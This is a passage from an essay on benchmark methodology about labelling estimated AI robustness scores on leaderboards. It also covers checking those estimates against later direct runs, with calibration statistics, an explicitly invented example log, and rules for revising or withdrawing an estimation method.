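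The shared format from Batzner and colleagues has the same weakness. Version 0.2.2 of the *Every Eval Ever* schema has fields for a score's uncertainty and source, but none for whether the score is an estimate. The source type can be "evaluation run" or "documentation", and "documentation" includes anything copied from a leaderboard or paper, so a published estimate would get the same source type as a published measurement. One of the project's converters imports the Artificial Analysis indexes from the API, so it can't restore an estimate flag that the API doesn't supply.

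A contributor can describe an estimate in the schema's free-form "additional details", but software that calculates averages won't check there, so a dedicated field would be better. Batzner and colleagues add a field if some source already reports it, most contributors consider it necessary for interpreting a score, and others could supply it in future. A field that marks estimates seems to qualify, since RankedAGI already marks its own.

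Official statistics offer a model for such a field. SDMX, an international initiative for exchanging statistical data, has one-letter status codes for individual observations. E marks a value estimated by the agency that sends the data, and I marks one that the receiving agency imputed to fill a gap. F marks a forecast of a quantity that doesn't exist yet. Agencies can also add a free-text comment.

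SDMX revised the list in version 2.2 to clarify the difference between E (estimated value) and I (value imputed by a receiving agency). The distinction would be useful on leaderboards too, because a developer estimating its own model's score may know about unpublished tests and has an interest in the result, while an operator filling a gap has only the public evidence. An operator's proxy estimate is closest to I. F (forecast value) would be wrong, because the model already exists and would get a definite score if someone ran the test.

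A benchmark file should require a status for every result and treat a missing one as unknown. Under SDMX's *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released*, users can assume that an observation without a code is "Normal". Copying that rule would be risky because an estimate would look like an ordinary observation if software dropped its code.

Even a required status column fails if people ignore it. Putting measured and estimated scores in separate columns gives more protection:

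| model | measured_score | estimated_score | status | low_90 | high_90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.80 | | measured | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| K | | 0.65 | estimated by operator | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| L | | | no result | | |

A program that reads only the measured scores finds no score for K, so its user has to decide whether to include the estimate. The rest of the label can go in the same file or in a second one linked by a record number. After a direct run, the operator should add the result as a new record and keep the old estimate with its original date, since overwriting it would remove the evidence of how accurate it was.

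Charts need similar care because people share them as images. A hollow marker with a bar for the interval distinguishes K from the measured models. The word "estimated" should be next to the marker, because a caption under the chart is easy to crop out.

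## Checking estimates against later direct runs

An operator can check whether 90% prediction intervals contain about nine in ten later results by keeping the original estimates and comparing them with direct runs as those become available.

### Freezing the estimate

The comparison is fair only if nobody can adjust the estimate after seeing the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Publish the estimate, its interval and the version of the method before seeing any direct result, with a timestamp that the operator can't change. Save the proxy results and panel data too, so that others can recalculate the estimate.
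2. State which direct run will count, including the model version, system prompt, reasoning setting, safeguards, harness, judge and number of items.
3. Run the target benchmark in that configuration.
4. Record the error, which is the estimate minus the direct result. If Model K's estimate was 0.65 and the run gives 0.58, the error is +0.07.
5. Show the direct result on the leaderboard, and keep the estimate beside it in a public log.

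The second step is difficult when the model doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) deals with this problem in research that uses language models to label data, where researchers can try different prompts until a model gives the finding they want. Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to register the whole analysis and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The registration names the eligible model families, defines an invalid answer, and sets the share of invalid answers above which the researchers move on to the next model. An outsider should be able to tell from the registration whether a new model qualifies.

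Most of these rules also work for a robustness log, except the one about invalid answers. A blank answer may be a refusal, so dropping models with many blanks could remove the most cautious ones.

The operator should be able to add corrections to the log but never edit or delete an entry. Codesota's *Registry log*, a public list of benchmark results, works this way. Each row gives the time of entry, the date of the result, the model, the claimed value and the source. Unverified results stay visible with a label. A log of estimates would also need columns for each estimate's interval and method version.

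No leaderboard seems to have published its estimates beside later direct results, for robustness or for general capability. RankedAGI regenerates its estimates whenever its data change and doesn't mention an archive of earlier ones. Artificial Analysis replaces its estimate for a model once it has evaluated that model, so it probably has many pairs of estimates and direct results. An outsider could look for these pairs in dated copies such as Raschka's gallery. However, the gallery moved to version 5.0 of the index in November 2026, and an estimate for one version can't be checked against a score on another.

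The closest precedent comes from research on capability scores. The first version of *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, released in May 2024, included its prediction formulas and a promise to check them after four months. The check covered 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the paper reports that the predictions were accurate. Robustness scores follow general capability much less closely than capability scores do, so this result is weak evidence for the accuracy of robustness estimates.

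### Why hiding known scores is a weaker test

An operator who doesn't want to wait for a direct run can do a back-test by hiding a known score, predicting it from the rest of the table and comparing the two. RankedAGI tests its method this way. Back-tests are quick and cheap, but they usually make a method look more accurate than it is.

One reason is that the table still includes other models from the hidden model's family, and often models released after it. A new model's family may be untested, and no later models exist yet. The hidden scores also come mostly from well-tested models, because those have the most scores to hide. This matters because the error varies widely between models, by about fortyfold in the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used.

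Repeated tuning adds to the problem, because a method gradually adapts to the hidden scores if the operator keeps whichever version does best on them. This probably did little harm to BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of method and scale, but the 15 best had median errors between 4.62 and 4.67 points, so choosing among them made almost no difference. On a panel of 18 models, versions would differ more, and much of the difference would be due to chance.

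Thomas and colleagues show that tuned settings can carry over poorly to a new model. Seven of their prompt configurations had produced a false finding on the previous model, but six of them did not produce it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after they registered the experiment.

Back-tests differ in how much they hide:

| Back-test | What the method can still use | What a good result shows |
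|---|---|---|
| Hide scattered scores at random | The model's other scores, its siblings and later models | The method can fill gaps for models already in the table |
| Hide a whole model, then reveal only its proxy results | Siblings and later models | The method can handle a newly added model |
| Hide everything after a date | Only results that existed by then | The method would have worked on the next models |

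A stricter version of the whole-model test also leaves out related models. Smola compared the two versions by predicting a model's remaining scores from five selected benchmarks. The figures are R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average score of the models used for fitting.

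| Table of scores | Random models left out | Whole families left out |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MTEB, tests of text-embedding models | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| HELM Lite | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Earlier version of the BenchPress table | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Leaving out related models barely changes the figure on MMLU but nearly halves it on HELM Lite. The last row suggests that hiding scores at random can make a method look more accurate than it would be for a model with no known scores. On a later version of the BenchPress table, random hiding gave an error less than half that of predicting the benchmark average. When whole models were left out, Smola's method was hardly better than the average. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the methods and the versions of the table differ. Estimating the correlations differently raised the 0.05 to 0.29, though that change could be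 due to chance.

Hiding everything after a cutoff date comes closest to real use, but the result can still mislead if new models generally score higher than old ones. A method can then look accurate by predicting that new models are better, even if it can't tell the new models apart from one another. Smola tested this on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. With a cutoff of January 2025, R² was 0.64 against the old models' average but −0.96 against the new models' average. The negative value means that the method did worse than predicting the new models' average for each of them, though nobody could have known that average in advance.

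Every step that learns from the data, including calculating the averages used to standardise a benchmark, has to exclude the hidden scores. Even then, anyone designing the method today already knows which models came later. The choice of test models also matters. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on newer models, but only on those with more than 20 known scores, while a model that needs a robustness estimate may have just three.

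### A log of eight estimates

This invented log continues the Model K example. All eight estimates use the same method, whose panel has an average score of 0.56. The last column gives the direct result for the same developer's previous model.

| Model | Estimate | 90% interval | Direct result | Error | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.65 | 0.38–0.92 | 0.58 | +0.07 | 0.62 |
| M | 0.72 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.69 |
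| N | 0.48 | 0.21–0.75 | 0.35 | +0.13 | 0.47 |
| P | 0.60 | 0.33–0.87 | 0.29 | +0.31 | 0.58 |
| Q | 0.55 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.38 |
| R | 0.77 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.71 |
| S | 0.43 | 0.16–0.70 | 0.51 | −0.08 | 0.44 |
| T | 0.68 | 0.41–0.95 | 0.55 | +0.13 | 0.57 |

An operator should report the same measures for the estimates and for two simpler methods: giving every model the panel average, and copying the developer's previous score.

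| Measure | Proxy estimate | Panel average | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, with sign | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Median absolute error | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Pairs in the right order | 21 of 28 | No order | 21 of 28 |
| Results inside the 90% interval | 7 of 8 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The mean error is signed, so errors in opposite directions cancel and a shared bias remains. These estimates were 7 points too high on average. The standard error of this mean is about 4.5 points (the standard deviation of the errors, 12.6 points, divided by √8), so the apparent bias could be due to chance.

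The absolute errors show how far off the estimates were, regardless of direction. The median describes a typical estimate and is barely affected by P's error, which accounts for more than a third of the total. Reporting the mean as well is useful because it reflects large misses, which readers also need to know about.

The estimates put a pair of models in the right order if the model with the higher estimate also had the higher direct result. Eight models make 28 pairs, and seven were in the wrong order. Model P was in three of those seven, so the 28 pairs are not independent tests.

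The estimates had a mean absolute error 2 points lower than that of the panel average, but 1 point higher than that of the previous models' scores. On this evidence, the operator has no reason to prefer the proxy to copying the previous score. The evidence is weak, though, because the 2-point improvement over the panel average has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take roughly 100 checks.

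### How many checks are needed

If 90% intervals are honest, meaning that each really has a 90% chance of containing the direct result, 20 direct runs should produce about two misses. With independent misses, the chance of exactly k is

C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 20. Adding up the terms gives the first row of the table. The other rows show what happens if the intervals really contain fewer results than they should.

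| True coverage | Five or more misses in 20 | Six or more misses in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 1% |
| 80% | 37% | 20% |
| 70% | 76% | 58% |
| 50% | 99% | 98% |

Six misses in 20 runs are strong evidence that the intervals are poorly calibrated, but two or three misses don't show that they are well calibrated, because intervals that contain only 80% of results would usually miss fewer than six times. With 100 runs, 16 or more misses would occur about 4% of the time for well-calibrated intervals and 87% of the time for intervals with 80% coverage.

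These figures hold only if one miss doesn't make another more likely. If the 20 models were ten pairs of siblings, and the siblings in each pair always missed together, six or more misses would occur about 7% of the time with correctly calibrated intervals, not 1%.

A small panel has a similar effect. In the earlier conformal example, the margin was the largest of nine panel errors. If all 20 intervals use that margin, six or more misses occur when the six largest of the 29 errors all belong to new models. Even if the new models are just like the panel, the chance of this is

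(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15)/(29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24) ≈ 8%

The operator should also decide in advance when to count the misses, for example after 20 runs and again after 40. Counting after every run and stopping at the first bad streak would cause more false alarms.

Short direct runs can be used to check the estimates. A proxy with a correlation of 0.72 leaves an error of about 0.143, and a 50-item run adds a sampling error of about 0.07. The combined error is about 0.16, compared with 0.145 for a 500-item run. Twenty 50-item runs use as many items as two 500-item runs and give far more evidence about the method. The operator has to widen the intervals slightly to allow for the extra sampling error, and should do so before the runs.

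### Which models get checked

People don't choose models for direct runs at random. They tend to start with popular models, which often have more proxy results and so may be easier to predict. They also test models whose estimates look suspicious, and those estimates are more likely to be wrong. Developers can also skew the log toward models that beat their estimates by running the benchmark themselves and publishing only good results.

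Suppose a leaderboard has estimated scores for 40 models, and readers suspect that ten of the estimates are too high. Those ten are 12 points too high on average, and the other 30 have an average error of zero, so the average error over all 40 is +3 points. If the operator runs the ten suspicious models and two others, the average error in the log will be about +10 points.

The operator could fix this by running all ten suspicious models and five chosen at random from the other 30. Each of those five represents six models, so it counts six times in the average. The average is then right apart from chance, and readers still get the results they most wanted.

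The log should record why each model was run, and the operator should hold the lottery in public. If a model picked in the lottery is unavailable, the operator should record that in the log, because quietly replacing it with an easier model would bring the bias back.

### Finding out why an estimate missed

P's estimate was 31 points too high, and its direct result fell below the interval. It makes sense to start with explanations that would invalidate the comparison, since these are also the easiest to check.

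**The direct run may have used the wrong configuration.** To check, the operator can compare the record of the direct run with the configuration in the frozen estimate. Results from Helm and colleagues suggest that a different system prompt could be enough to explain the miss. If P's settings differ, the operator has to repeat the run with the right ones.

A developer may have updated P without changing its name. If the proxy evaluation is run again and P's score has fallen by much more than sampling error, the model or its filters have probably changed since the estimate.

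If the direct run used a different judge or test version, the stored answers can be scored again with the judge that scored the panel. Scoring alone can change results considerably. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, from the newsletter tairc, reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025 because the software had rejected some correct mathematics answers over their formatting. The average result on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

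Smola left those mathematics results out of his tests by date because the leaderboard's scoring had changed over time. Revised questions also make earlier and later scores hard to compare. Epoch AI found errors in about 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. When a model has results on both versions, Epoch AI's index uses only those from the second. An estimate made for one version of a test should not be checked against results from another.

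If the configuration, model and judge all match, the successful attacks may reveal a weak proxy. For example, if most of them hid the request in a long conversation and the proxy used only single messages, the proxy missed something that the target benchmark measures. Results for other models from the same developer can help here, since a weak proxy will often misjudge them in the same direction.

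If P's interval was well calibrated, an error of at least 31 points in either direction had a probability of about 6%, and the chance of at least one such error among eight models was about 40%. The direct run is also noisy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that randomness in a model's answers can move a benchmark score by 1 to 3 points between runs. P's result is 4 points outside its interval, so noise of that size would not fully explain the miss.

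For every direct run, the operator should check the configuration, model version and judge before calculating the error. An operator who looks for mistakes only after a miss will exclude some misses but keep hits that had the same mistakes. Invalid comparisons stay in the log, with the reason, but don't count towards coverage.

### When to widen, refit or withdraw

The operator should publish the rules for changing the method before the first check, because it's tempting to be lenient later. These would be reasonable rules for a review after 20 valid checks of randomly chosen models:

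| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Four or fewer misses | Keep the intervals |
| Five misses | Widen the intervals |
| Six or more misses | Stop publishing new estimates until a refit |
| Mean error more than two standard errors from zero | Refit |
| No clear gain over the panel average or the previous model | Withdraw the method |

The thresholds are judgment calls. Each rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, and using several together makes false alarms more likely. If the panel is very small or many of the models are closely related, even well-calibrated intervals will have five or six misses more often, so the thresholds should be higher.

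To widen the intervals, the operator can use the errors in the log as the second group in the conformal method. With 20 absolute errors ranked from smallest to largest, the margin's position is 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the new margin is the second-largest error. The eight errors in the example are too few for a 90% interval, but they allow an 80% interval with a margin of 0.31, the largest error.

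If the estimates are too high on average, the operator should refit the line with the new direct results added to the panel, because widening the intervals doesn't correct a bias. The refitted method needs a new version number and a new count of misses. Applying the refitted method to old log entries would be a back-test, because the refit already used those results.

For the last rule, "clear" could mean a gain of at least one standard error. Suppose the differences in absolute error vary as much as those in the log between the estimates and the panel average. After 20 checks, a proxy with a correlation of 0.72 would then fail this test against the panel average about one time in ten, and a useless proxy would pass about one time in six. Wrongly withdrawing a method does little harm if the previous model's score predicts almost as well.

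A single estimate must be withdrawn without waiting for a review if, for example, the model is updated, its proxy result is corrected, or a new version of the target benchmark is released. The frozen entry stays in the log with the date and reason for the withdrawal.
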